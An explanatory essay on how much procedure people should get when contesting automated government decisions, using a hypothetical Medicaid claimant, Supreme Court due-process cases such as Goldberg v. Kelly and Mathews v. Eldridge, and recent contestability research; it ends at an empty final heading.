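# How Much Procedure Should Contesting an AI Decision Require?

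## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

To contest an automated decision is to argue that a decision made by software, or by an official who largely followed it, is wrong, and to ask for a different one. Government agencies in the United States use such software to help decide who receives disability care or unemployment pay. Insurers use it to approve treatments, lenders to grant credit, and online platforms to close accounts. A person who receives an unfavorable decision may get a form letter or a hearing before an independent judge, and the law has no single rule for how much procedure the decision-maker must provide.

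In a hypothetical case, Marjorie Pell has a spinal injury and lives in her own apartment. Medicaid, the state-run, largely federally funded health program for people with low incomes, pays for an aide 42 hours a week. Each year a nurse visits, fills out a long questionnaire and enters the answers into software that calculates Pell's weekly hours. This year the result is 29. An official signs a letter telling her that her hours will fall next month because her "assessed level of need" has changed. As far as Pell can tell, her condition has not changed.

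The software is the automated system, whether it applies fixed rules or a learned model, which its developers have fitted to past cases. The cut is an automated decision even though an official signed it. If the state's rules entitle Pell to 42 hours, the loss of 13 of them is a wrongful denial, meaning the refusal or termination of something the rules in force entitled her to. If the legislature had capped everybody at 29 hours, she would have a grievance against the legislature but could not point to an error in the decision.

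Pell might begin with reconsideration, a first-level appeal on paper that the same agency decides, usually through a different official. Later she might obtain fresh ("de novo") review, in which someone decides the case anew, often on new evidence, instead of asking only whether the first official acted reasonably. Interim protection would keep her at 42 hours in the meantime. The nurse may have ticked a wrong box, a mistake that affects only Pell. Or the formula may leave out the time it takes to move a person from bed to wheelchair, which would be a shared error, one fault that produces the same mistake in many cases. The error rate is the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that change the outcome wholly or partly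 in the person's favor.

Something close to Pell's case happened in Idaho. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on automated government decisions, describes how the state adopted a new Medicaid assessment in 2011. Assessors scored each person's need for help with feeding, toileting and dressing, then entered the scores into a digital "Budget Tool" whose formulas the state called a trade secret. The legal aid office soon received many calls from people who had lost benefits and didn't know why. Lawyers sued in 2012. In 2016 a federal court held that the system fell below the constitutional minimum. The court gave beneficiaries access to information about the assessment and required the state to ensure that each had a suitable representative to help contest the result. In March 2024 the two sides were still in court, by then over the user's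 manual for the replacement system.

### What there is to argue about

Landau and colleagues define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. The word "effectively" matters most, because a right of appeal does little for someone who cannot discover what she has to prove. *Challenging the Machine*, a companion article in Lawfare by the workshop's organizers, adds that the opportunity to contest must suit the capacities and circumstances of the person using it.

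The possible grounds depend on the system. If the software applies fixed rules, Pell can argue that it has the wrong facts about her or that the agency misapplied a rule. Where the law leaves the agency some choice of method, she can also object to the method. With a learned model, she can raise further questions, such as whether its developers trained it on people like her and whether it predicts what the decision legally depends on. Landau and colleagues also count officials' misreadings of sound recommendations, and the errors that any probabilistic tool makes even when everyone has done their work properly. Errors of this last kind are awkward to contest because Pell might be able to prove the result wrong but not find anyone at fault.

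Lawyers at the workshop described hearings that did not address the legal question. The standard for Medicaid care is medical necessity, so Pell would expect to explain how long she needs to get out of bed and to bathe. The judges in these hearings treated that as irrelevant and asked only whether the assessor had entered the right answers. One assessment had 286 questions, of which 60 affected the result, so the person had to find a wrong answer and show that it was among the 60 without knowing how the algorithm worked. Landau and colleagues call this "criteria displacement." They recommend that anyone with a right to contest be able to present factors that bear on the legal standard, including factors the software ignores. The accounts are anonymous and don't show how common such hearings are, but the recommendation does not depend on their frequency, because without it a hearing can find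 little beyond data-entry errors.

### How much of the decision the software makes

Automation comes in degrees. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) lists possible uses of AI in unemployment claims in rough order of their influence on the outcome. At the low end, software gathers documents into one file or turns scanned pages into text, as the US Postal Service has done since 1965. Further along, it summarizes and translates documents, checks draft decisions for mistakes, groups similar cases and answers claimants' routine questions. It has more influence when it flags claims as suspected fraud or proposes a decision for a human adjudicator to review. At the high end, it decides some issues, or whole claims, with no human involved. Martin and colleagues place Michigan's fraud-detection system, which falsely accused thousands of people of cheating on unemployment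 benefits, at this end.

They conclude that scrutiny should rise with the software's autonomy, and that rules which treat every use alike will block harmless ones. If claimants could opt out of software that only checks forms for blank entries, an agency would have to run two systems side by side, and everybody's claim would take longer. This is hard to dispute for software with little autonomy. For software in the middle of the range, though, formal autonomy is a poor guide to influence. In an example from Landau and colleagues, an automated system gives a loan applicant a credit score of 580, and the rule allows approval only above 580. A loan officer reads the score, applies the rule and refuses the loan. The officer formally made the final decision, but could not have decided otherwise once the score arrived. Landau and colleagues therefore apply their recommendations to software that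 supports decisions as well as to software that makes them.

Pell's official may be in the same position as the loan officer, if the agency's rules or the size of the caseload leave no room to depart from 29. Pell would learn more from how often officials depart from the output, and whether they have information the software lacks, than from the signature. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that an official with real discretion can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so the person contesting the decision has to learn how the official used the output as well as how the software produced it.

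### Recourse, explanation and oversight

Computer scientists have given far more attention to a related idea called recourse, which is advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that they would have gotten the loan if their income were $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote write that recourse is forward-looking and supposes a cooperative setting in which the applicant accepts the refusal as sound. Contesting challenges a decision already made, and it is adversarial because the institution may have reasons to prefer that an error stay hidden. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes the same distinction. In Pell's case, recourse would be grotesque because it would mean telling her that she could have kept her 42 hours by losing more of the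 use of her arms.

An explanation alone does not enable a person to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She now knows why she lost, but she cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it. The organization chose what to tell her and took no information from her in return.

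Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting from justification, by which they mean whether an institution should be using a model at all. Experts answer that from the model's record over a whole population, and the developers and the institution must show that it is reliable, whereas in a contest the person affected has to find the error. Landau and colleagues draw the boundary less tightly. They want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, so that people can challenge the system as a whole before it harms many of them. Still, the two kinds of challenge call for different evidence, because a model with an excellent record can be wrong about Pell, and proof of that one error is weak evidence about its overall record.

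Human oversight, finally, takes place before the decision goes out. A conscientious official who checks the software's output may catch mistakes in the cases of people who would never have appealed. But the official works from the file. If the nurse wrongly recorded that Pell can bathe alone, the official will read the same error, which Pell could have corrected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest as separate safeguards.

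### The parts of procedure

Procedure has several parts, and an agency can provide some without the others. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, listed the elements of a hearing in his influential article *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975). His list, as Ballotpedia reproduces it, includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, a chance to argue against it, the right to call witnesses and to cross-examine hostile ones, knowledge of the opposing evidence, and the opportunity to have a lawyer. For automated decisions, it is more useful to divide procedure somewhat differently and include what happens to the person while she waits and after she wins. In Pell's case, the parts might look like this.

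| Part | Lean version | Generous version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter announcing fewer hours | A letter in plain words that mentions the software and explains how to object, and by when |
| Reasons | "Assessed level of need has changed" | The answers that lowered the total, and by how much |
| Access to the file | The final score | The questionnaire, the nurse's notes and the scoring rules |
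| Chance to reply | A comment box on a form | Time and help to gather medical evidence |
| Oral hearing | None | A hearing with witnesses, at which Pell can question the nurse |
| Independent decider | A colleague of the first official | A judge outside the agency who conducts fresh review |
| Interim protection | The cut takes effect at once | 42 hours until the final ruling |
| Remedy | Another run of the same software | Restored hours, repayment for lost care and a repair to the formula |

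American constitutional law guarantees only some of this. According to the *Constitution Annotated*, the federal government's official commentary (GPO (2022)), the core is notice and a hearing before an impartial decider, in a form that varies with the interests at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the Supreme Court held that the decider should state reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, but need not write a full opinion. The agency also had to let the recipient bring a lawyer. It did not have to pay for one, and the Court has since presumed that poor litigants have no right to an appointed lawyer unless they might lose their physical liberty. The Court has not settled whether due process entitles people in administrative cases to discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents before a hearing, so someone contesting an automated decision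 may have no constitutional right to obtain the scoring formula that way.

If one part of the process is missing, the others can fail. Stewart describes appeals in which reviewers have unlimited discretion because nobody has published a standard for success, and credit bureaus that admit an error but don't correct the record. Agencies are supposed to provide interim protection by continuing benefits during an appeal, but participants in the 2024 workshop reported that state agencies and the Social Security Administration often do this incorrectly. People may have as few as ten days to appeal, counted from the day the agency sent the notice.

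Pasquale (2021) argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that some parts of the process should not be adjustable. In all but the most trivial or routine disputes with government, he would guarantee a chance to explain one's case, a human decision maker, an explanation and an appeal. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning system end their benefits without appeal, and he argues that courts should refuse to enforce the bargain. He wants a human to decide more for the sake of dignity than accuracy, because he thinks whoever judges a person should be the kind of being who could be in that person's place. He knew of no final court ruling on whether due process requires a human, and a reader who cares mainly about correct results could accept the other three guarantees and leave open whether a human must decide. American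 courts instead apply the Mathews test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce error, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

### When due process applies at all

That balance applies only when the government acts and its action affects an interest that counts as liberty or property. Both conditions follow from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth, which bars the states from doing so.

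Property in this sense includes more than land and money. Since around 1970 the Supreme Court has extended it to government benefits, provided that the person has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to them. Needing or hoping for a benefit is not enough. The claim has to come from an existing rule or understanding, usually a statute that sets conditions for receiving the benefit. Pell has such a claim if Medicaid's rules guarantee care to people who meet stated criteria. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a teacher whose one-year contract had run out had no such claim, because nothing in the university's rules entitled him to another year. A legislature may still reduce or abolish a benefit, but under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) it cannot create an entitlement and also authorize officials to take it away without fair process.

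The requirement of government action excludes far more automated decisions. According to GPO, the Court asks whether the state is closely enough tied to the particular act that did the harm. Neither regulation nor public funding is enough. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Court held that nursing homes closely regulated by the state were not performing acts of the state when they discharged or transferred Medicaid patients. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), a state law allowed workers' compensation insurers to stop paying for a treatment while a reviewer considered whether it was necessary. The insurers made that choice themselves, so the Constitution did not require them to warn the worker first.

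Pell can invoke the Due Process Clause because a state agency cut her hours, even if a contractor wrote the software. The clause would ordinarily not help her if her private insurer refused prior authorization, the approval it requires before a patient receives a treatment. That refusal may hurt her as badly and may come from similar software.

Private firms owe procedure mainly when a statute or a contract requires it. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act impose duties on businesses that judge people's credit, and Stewart notes that the first requires disclosure of adverse actions and a way to dispute errors. By contrast, Section 230, another federal law, protects platforms from much of the liability for content their users post. In all six platform cases that Stewart collected, the claims failed on such legal grounds even though the plaintiffs had obtained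 full evidence about the algorithm, though Stewart acknowledges that six cases prove little. Contracts can also take procedure away. Pasquale observes that employers have used them to move disputes with their workers out of court and into private arbitration. A merchant whose account an online marketplace closes may have no appeal beyond the one the marketplace wrote into its terms of service.

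## How does administrative law decide how much procedure is due?

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions about cutting off benefits, issued six years apart, established how administrative law determines how much procedure is due. The first, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned New Yorkers on welfare. One of the twenty people who sued, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments because he refused counseling and rehabilitation for drug addiction. He said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, though nobody had determined whether he used drugs.

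After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure for stopping payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss the doubts with that person first. If a supervisor shared the doubts, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could include a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear before an independent state hearing officer, give evidence and question witnesses only after payments had stopped. State rules set short deadlines for this later hearing, but the lawyers conceded in court that officials did not meet them. Both sides accepted that recipients were owed a full hearing, but they disagreed about whether it had to come before payments stopped.

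Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that it did, because a person on welfare has nothing else to live on. To stop payments during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits," and someone who is looking for food and rent money is badly placed to argue with a bureaucracy. A written statement was not enough. Most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not pay for help, and the writer of a letter cannot change course on seeing what troubles the official. Nor could the caseworker put their side, since he had usually gathered the evidence against them. Before ending welfare, an agency therefore had to provide:

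1. timely notice, with detailed reasons;
2. a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to present evidence and arguments orally;
3. permission to bring a lawyer;
4. an impartial decision maker, who had taken no part in the decision under review;
5. a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing;
6. a statement of the reasons and of the evidence relied on.

This was less than a trial, since the agency did not need to compile a complete record. The Court left open whether people who dispute no facts have a right to be heard in person. Brennan accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, but thought it could limit the loss by holding hearings promptly. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that the government would now have to pay money it did not owe. He wrote that the majority had simply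 weighed one interest against another and that nobody could know "what tomorrow's balance will be." Chief Justice Burger's dissent, which the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) printed with a companion case, urged the justices to hold back and let agencies develop procedures that the agencies could adjust without long delays.

### Friendly's case for restraint

Litigants soon made the argument in other fields. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) cites a count by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who found that federal court complaints about denied procedure rose 350 percent from the 1960s to the 1970s. Civil litigation as a whole rose 70 percent.

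In 1975, during this growth, Friendly argued for limits. He disliked the tendency to turn administration into litigation. On Parkin's account, he thought the Court had settled too quickly on a contest between two sides, and that welfare agencies might have tried an investigative model, in which the deciding official also looks for the facts. He asked for experiments, empirical studies, and few absolute rules.

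Friendly also made an argument about money that the Supreme Court took up a year later. A program's funds are limited, so if an agency spends them on hearings for people whom a first review has found probably ineligible, the cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving," as Justice Powell wrote, citing Friendly.

How far this is true depends on the program. Where a state has a fixed budget for home care and a waiting list, money spent on hearings could have paid for someone's aide. Disability insurance pays everyone who meets the conditions in the statute, so a more expensive appeals process doesn't reduce anyone's check unless Congress decides that it should. Friendly's argument is incomplete even for a fixed budget, because a person whom the agency wrongly cuts off is also one of the deserving, and some of the money saved by skipping her hearing should have gone to her.

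### Eldridge's benefits

The later decision, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reached the opposite result. Justice Powell's (1976) majority opinion describes a dispute that began, like Pell's, with a questionnaire. Eldridge had received Social Security disability insurance, a benefit for workers funded by payroll taxes, since 1968. He had chronic anxiety and a strained back, and was later found to have diabetes. In March 1972, the state agency that monitored his condition sent him the questionnaire. He answered that his condition had not improved and named the doctors who had treated him.

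The agency got reports from Eldridge's physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability ended in May. It said that his diabetes was under control, his back did not severely restrict him, and his emotional problems no longer kept him from all the work he was qualified to do. It also told him he could ask for time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency made its finding final, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and in July Eldridge learned that his payments would stop after that month.

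Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the agency. The judge's decision came 10 to 11 months after the hearing was requested. Because reconsideration came first, a person waited more than a year after the last payment for that decision, though anyone who won got the missing money back. Eldridge skipped these steps and sued, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to the hearing before his payments stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed them in February 1976 by six votes to two.

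Powell reached this result by weighing the three factors of the *Mathews* test: the private interest, the risk of error and the value of a further safeguard, and the government's burden. He judged that disability recipients like Eldridge had a real interest, but a smaller one than welfare recipients had. Those who won received back pay, so only their income during the wait was at stake. (This reasoning fits care less well than money, because a state can reimburse Pell for an aide she hired but can't give her the baths she went without.) Disability insurance also wasn't limited to the poor, so a recipient might have savings, a pension or a working spouse. Powell admitted that the contrast with welfare "can be overstated." People had to be unable to work to qualify, so they could hardly take a job while they waited, and in 1965 half the families of disabled workers had less than $940 in cash,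 stocks and bonds.

Still, Powell expected other public aid to support families who fell below subsistence. About 480,000 of the two million disabled workers also received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people in need, and officials had to offer a hearing before ending it. Groups supporting Eldridge had pointed out that this program used the same definition of disability, so a worker whom the agency no longer considered disabled could not turn to it. Powell answered that food stamps and local welfare were still available.

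To assess the risk of error, Powell began with what officials had to find out. Welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, while disability cases depended mostly on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports by physician specialists," supported by X-rays and laboratory results. Doctors can convey such findings on paper at least as well as in person. The agency also disclosed its tentative reasons and a summary of the evidence before it acted, and the recipient's representative could read the whole file. The recipient himself could not read the medical reports in it, a restriction that even Powell called "curious." The two sides disputed how often appeals succeeded, but Powell did not treat those figures as controlling.

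Eldridge's own dispute supports this reasoning up to a point. An X-ray can help settle whether a man has a strained back or arthritis of the spine. But if the question is whether anxiety keeps him from every job he could otherwise do, an official might well learn something by talking to him.

Powell had little evidence about cost. If payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one, and the agency would recover little from those who lost. Nobody could predict how many more hearings there would be, and the parties' estimates of the expense varied widely, so he concluded only that the cost "would not be insubstantial." Weighing the three factors, he held that notice, reasons and a chance to reply in writing were enough before payments stopped, given that a full hearing would follow.

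Courts have since used the three factors well beyond benefits cases. Parkin lists the termination of parental rights, commitment to mental hospitals, deportation and the detention of citizens as enemy combatants. But in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to apply them to a dispute about the method of giving notice, and said it had never regarded *Mathews* as an all-embracing test.

### Typical cases and good faith

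Powell wrote that the rules of due process follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions," so he did not ask whether Eldridge himself needed a hearing. This approach is practical because an agency needs one procedure for each kind of decision, and it often cannot tell which cases are exceptional without doing the work that a hearing would do. But a person whose case does depend on credibility gets the paper procedure too.

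How much this matters depends on how broadly a court defines the class of cases. In *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989), Kubitschek reads the test as sensitive to individual situations. She suggests that rural kidney patients who drive to dialysis several times a week might be entitled to more procedure before losing a driver's license than city dwellers who drive for weekend outings. That is hard to reconcile with Powell's words unless rural dialysis patients form a class of their own. Powell's opinion doesn't fix the size of the class, so a court could have considered terminations for psychiatric conditions separately from those for bad backs, and might then have found that written procedures served the first group poorly.

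Powell also chose to give "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials in charge that their procedures treated claims fairly, especially since a hearing and judicial review came later. He had some grounds for trusting them, because agencies differ from courts in origin and function, and trial procedure is not always the best way to find the facts.

Kubitschek, who had represented hundreds of disability claimants, argued that the Social Security Administration had not earned this deference. At various times over the previous 25 years, it had practiced "nonacquiescence." When a federal appeals court ruled against it on a point of law, the agency obeyed the ruling in the winner's case but kept applying its own policy to everyone else, even in the region where that court's rulings were binding. An official who does this may be sincere, but he is not applying the law as the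 courts have declared it. An earlier hearing would not fix the problem by itself, since the agency's hearing officers could apply the same policy. But the example shows that good faith is a question of fact, on which a court can take evidence.

### Objections to the Mathews test

Justice Brennan, who wrote *Goldberg*, dissented in *Mathews* with Justice Marshall. He pointed out that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. Brennan called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He wrote that by granting disability benefits without requiring recipients to prove need, Congress had presumed that need.

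Powell could answer that one family's ruin does not show what usually happens. But that answer needs evidence of what does usually happen, and he had little beyond the 1965 figures, which if anything favor Brennan. Congress later took a view closer to the dissent. Kubitschek reports that in 1983 Congress let disability recipients keep their payments until an administrative law judge had ruled, and that it renewed this temporary law three times by 1988. A House report referred to "severe financial and emotional hardship." The statute counts against Powell's estimate of how well people could manage without the money, though it does not prove him wrong about the law, because Congress may always provide more procedure than the Constitution requires.

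A broader complaint is that judges guess at every quantity. Powell wrote no formula, but his reasoning can be put as arithmetic. Suppose an agency ends the benefits of 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If it offered hearings first, 500 people would ask for one, and the hearings would reveal 40 of the 100 mistakes. If each mistake would have done $5,000 of harm during the wait for a later hearing, the earlier hearings prevent $200,000 of harm. At $200 each, the hearings cost $100,000. If the 460 people who lose each drew $1,000 in benefits before their hearings, that adds $460,000, for a total cost of $560,000, far more than the harm prevented.

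If the agency can hold the hearings in a quarter of the time, their total cost falls from $560,000 to $215,000, which is close to their benefit. If the average harm is $15,000 because some families lose their homes, the hearings are worth $600,000, more than even the slow version costs. In 1976 the Court had no reliable figure for any of these quantities.

Kubitschek's article illustrates the difficulty. She applies the same three factors to the same program and reaches the opposite result, mainly because she disputes the Court's factual assumptions. Some of her evidence is shaky. She writes that two adjudicators working independently on the same disability case will disagree almost three-quarters of the time, citing congressional studies through a later book by Mashaw. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would disagree only half the time, so the figure can hardly mean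 what she takes it to mean. But even a much lower rate of disagreement would cast doubt on the idea that medical reports usually settle a disability case.

The quantities also change. Parkin describes three challenges to New York's debt collection rules, under which banks froze accounts that held only welfare or disability benefits, even though creditors could not legally take that money. In the first, Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three, lost access to her account for four and a half months and fell behind on her rent. In 1985, a federal appeals court applied the *Mathews* factors and upheld the rules, partly because debtors who were warned might hide their assets.

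By the time Bernie Huggins sued over a freeze in 2000, benefits arrived electronically with an identifying tag, and a bank could check for the tag before freezing anything. The judge in his case considered the 1985 ruling binding. In 2005, another judge in the same courthouse heard almost the same argument but reweighed the factors, found the cost of checking "negligible," and let the challenge proceed. Parkin, one of the lawyers who brought that challenge, argues that courts should reweigh the factors whenever the underlying facts change.

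That seems the right response to the complaint about guessing. A fixed rule about hearings also rests on guesses about harm, error and cost, but leaves them unstated. With Powell's three factors, a later court, or an agency with better records, at least knows which numbers to look for. The drawback is the kind of uncertainty Black predicted in 1970. Officials cannot be sure that a procedure they design will survive a challenge, and people who lose a benefit cannot be sure what to demand.

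Mashaw raised a more basic objection in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published the year of the decision. He argued that the Court had focused on questions of technique at the expense of questions of value. Under the *Mathews* test, a hearing is justified by the mistakes it prevents, but dignity, equality and participation might each justify one too.

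Suppose 29 hours was the correct figure for Pell all along. A hearing would not have changed it, so on the *Mathews* view she lost nothing by not having one. The legal scholar Frank Michelman, whom Parkin quotes, thought that people may care about taking part in decisions about themselves even when they fail and the outcome is the worst they can imagine. On that view, Pell was owed a chance to describe her mornings to the person who was about to cut her hours.

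An average error rate can also hide how unequally the errors fall. Suppose a paper procedure goes wrong for 5 percent of people who see a doctor regularly and for 20 percent of those who don't. If four-fifths of recipients are in the first group, the overall error rate is 8 percent, which a court might find tolerable, but the people with the worst access to medicine would face four times the risk. Powell repeated *Goldberg*'s requirement that procedure suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard," and a court could use those words to look at the second group separately, although his focus on the generality of cases weighs against doing so.

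Defenders of the test can reply that dignity provides no way to decide how much procedure is enough. Everybody has dignity, so it would seem to require a hearing for every parking ticket, and somebody would still have to decide which hearings were worth the money. Hearings also don't reliably treat people with dignity. The poverty-law scholar Lucie White, another of Parkin's sources, observed that intimidation and fear of retaliation can keep welfare recipients from speaking freely at their hearings, and she doubted that *Goldberg* had done much to make the system treat them with respect.

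These replies are stronger objections to giving everyone a trial-type hearing than to considering dignity at all. An honest letter of reasons and a conversation with the deciding official cost far less than a trial, and they give a person much of what Michelman had in mind. Improving accuracy may require different measures. Mashaw himself looked to better management of first decisions, and in a case like Eldridge's, a second medical examination might prevent more mistakes than a hearing would, though it would give the patient no say in the result.

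## What changes when an automated system makes the decision?

Powell's three factors apply to software as well as to caseworkers, but he applied them to a 1970s agency where officials read medical reports one at a time and each extra hearing cost about as much as the last. Suppose nurses in Pell's state used to set hours by their own judgment, and the state now uses the formula that gave her 29. Her need for care is the same, but the formula is likely to make different mistakes than the nurses did, and the cost of finding them has changed too.

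### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose 10,000 people in the state receive home care, and each year 500 of them get too few hours. If nurses set the hours, most of those mistakes will have separate causes, such as a rushed visit or a misheard answer, and a different nurse may get it right next year. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a formula that ignores transfers from bed to wheelchair, the 500 may be exactly the people who need lifting. The error rate is 5 percent in both cases, but the formula will give everyone who needs lifting too few hours again next year, and an appeal that only reruns the software will repeat the mistake.

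In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron write that programmers put incorrect rules into benefits software, usually through mistake or inattention.

An accident of this kind falls between two branches of administrative law, one for general rules and one for individual decisions. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that people have no right to individual hearings when the government makes a rule for a large number of them. They have to rely on politics and, now, often on a chance to comment on the proposed rule. Individual hearings are for decisions about one person's circumstances. If Pell's state had proposed to stop counting transfers, she could have objected beforehand. But if a programmer forgot them, she had no proposal to object to, even though 500 people lose hours just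 as they would under a published rule. A hearing won't help her either if it only checks the answers on the questionnaire, like those that lawyers described at the 2024 workshop. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) suggests part of a solution, which is a legal test for when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies. The agency would then owe the public some process for any update that met the test.

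Consistency also makes software easier to test than a nurse. A tester can enter an invented patient, change one answer, and see how the number of hours differs. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, tested state unemployment chatbots in roughly this way. They told Indiana's chatbot that they had earned $7,000, including $3,000 in one quarter. It misstated the earnings rules and replied that they met the first two requirements. Software with fixed rules gives the same answer every time, but a chatbot that composes its answers may not, so a tester has to ask it repeatedly.

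To measure an error rate, testers also need to know the right answers. These are easy to determine for an earnings threshold but hard for the number of hours a person with Pell's injury needs, because two good clinicians might disagree. Someone must also want to measure the error rate. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that even large, well-funded agencies have no incentive to audit themselves, and that judges normally handle cases one at a time.

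Many agencies rely on an official to check each result. But people tend to trust automated recommendations too much, which researchers call automation bias. Ho and colleagues quote a former deputy director at the US Department of Labor who worried about officials under pressure to clear a backlog who need only tick a box to accept a recommendation.

### What becomes cheaper

Once the state has paid for the software, each additional decision costs almost nothing, while a hearing costs the same as before. Suppose nurses' decisions cost $150 each, or $1.5 million for 10,000 people, and the state also holds 600 hearings at $500 each, for $300,000. Hearings take a sixth of the total budget. If software lowers the cost of a first decision to $20, the state spends $200,000 on decisions and still $300,000 on hearings, which now take 60 percent of the budget. An official might complain that appeals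 are using up the savings. Under the *Mathews* test, this complaint should count for little, because the hearings cost no more than before and the state can now afford more of them.

The savings don't always appear, however. Ho and colleagues describe software that Connecticut adopted in 2021 to sort renewals of food assistance into those that needed a worker's review and those that didn't. The average time to a decision went up. Officials thought that workers, with too little training, had mistrusted the software and repeated its work. (Time to decision is a rough measure, since it also depends on how fast applicants answer questions.)

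AI could also make the procedure cheaper. Caputo argues that general-purpose AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion, and let courts, Congress and the public question large records at much lower marginal cost. An agency could reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. He thinks existing technology could support this if it is tested and monitored in each field. He considers it more speculative that AI might one day verify whether an agency's reasoning is right.

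Software could compare Pell's questionnaire from this year with last year's, list the answers that lowered her total, and attach the nurse's notes. This is possible with existing technology and would give her much of what she needs to argue her case. An agency that can afford software to calculate 10,000 budgets will also struggle to make the familiar argument that printing the reasons for each one costs too much.

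Nevada has gone further by using AI in unemployment appeals. According to Ho and colleagues, the state arranged with Google to develop a tool that reads the transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision. The tool reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials ran dozens of tests before agreeing to a $1 million contract, and they say a human reviews every decision.

The case for cheaper reasons seems stronger to me than the case for cheaper judgment.

 

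A letter of reasons is reliable if the software takes the reasons directly from the calculation behind the decision. If a language model writes a plausible account afterwards without tracing that calculation, Pell may get a fluent but wrong explanation and waste her appeal answering it. The hours the tool saves on appeals may include those in which a referee would have noticed that a witness's dates didn't add up. Cheap AI will also help more people write appeals, so the total cost could rise even as each appeal costs less, though the money is well spent if the new appeals are good ones.

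### Many people at once

Losing thirteen hours of care harms Pell just as much whether a nurse or a formula makes the decision, so automation doesn't directly change the private interest. But it can change how long she waits for a decision on her appeal. In 2019, according to an audit report for the Wisconsin Legislature, people claiming unemployment benefits in that state filed 13,466 appeals and employers filed 2,474. If a software fault there wrongly denied 10,000 people and half of them appealed, the caseload would grow by nearly a third. Everyone appealing would wait longer, including people the fault hadn't affected. Powell thought the main thing at stake for Eldridge was his income during the wait, so a longer wait makes the private interest larger.

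Powell also assumed that someone who lost one benefit could fall back on others. That assumption is less likely to hold if the same software decides eligibility for several programs, because one wrong entry could end a family's Medicaid and food assistance in the same week.

### One repair, many cases

Citron, who named the subject "technological due process," points out that case-by-case balancing undervalues examining software. As Ho and colleagues summarize her argument, these tools operate at scale, so a small change resulting from one person's challenge may affect thousands or millions of cases.

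In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that schools must tell students why they face a short suspension and hear their side, but need not let them bring lawyers or cross-examine witnesses. Even a shortened trial would have burdened schools because they would have had to hold one for every suspension. By contrast, when an automated system applies one formula to every case, an expert has to find a fault in it only once.

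Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to examine Pell's formula and has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. At $20 an hour, Pell's lost care is worth $13,520 a year, so the examination is worth about $1,350 in her case alone, and no court would order it. But if all 500 people who need lifting have lost as much care as she has, repairing the formula is worth $6.76 million a year, and a 10 percent chance of doing so is worth $676,000.

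This is more a correction to how judges apply the *Mathews* test than a rejection of it. Powell himself told courts to consider the whole class of cases. A judge who does so should count the benefit to all 500 people and count the $60,000 cost once, instead of multiplying it by the number of future hearings.

The argument depends on the agency applying the correction to everyone, which it may not do. The Social Security Administration, for example, used to follow some rulings only in the winner's case. A learned model may also have no single faulty line to repair, and retraining it could correct Pell's result while making someone else's wrong. Pell also has little reason to hire the expert herself, since she would gain at most $13,520 a year.

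### Compared with what?

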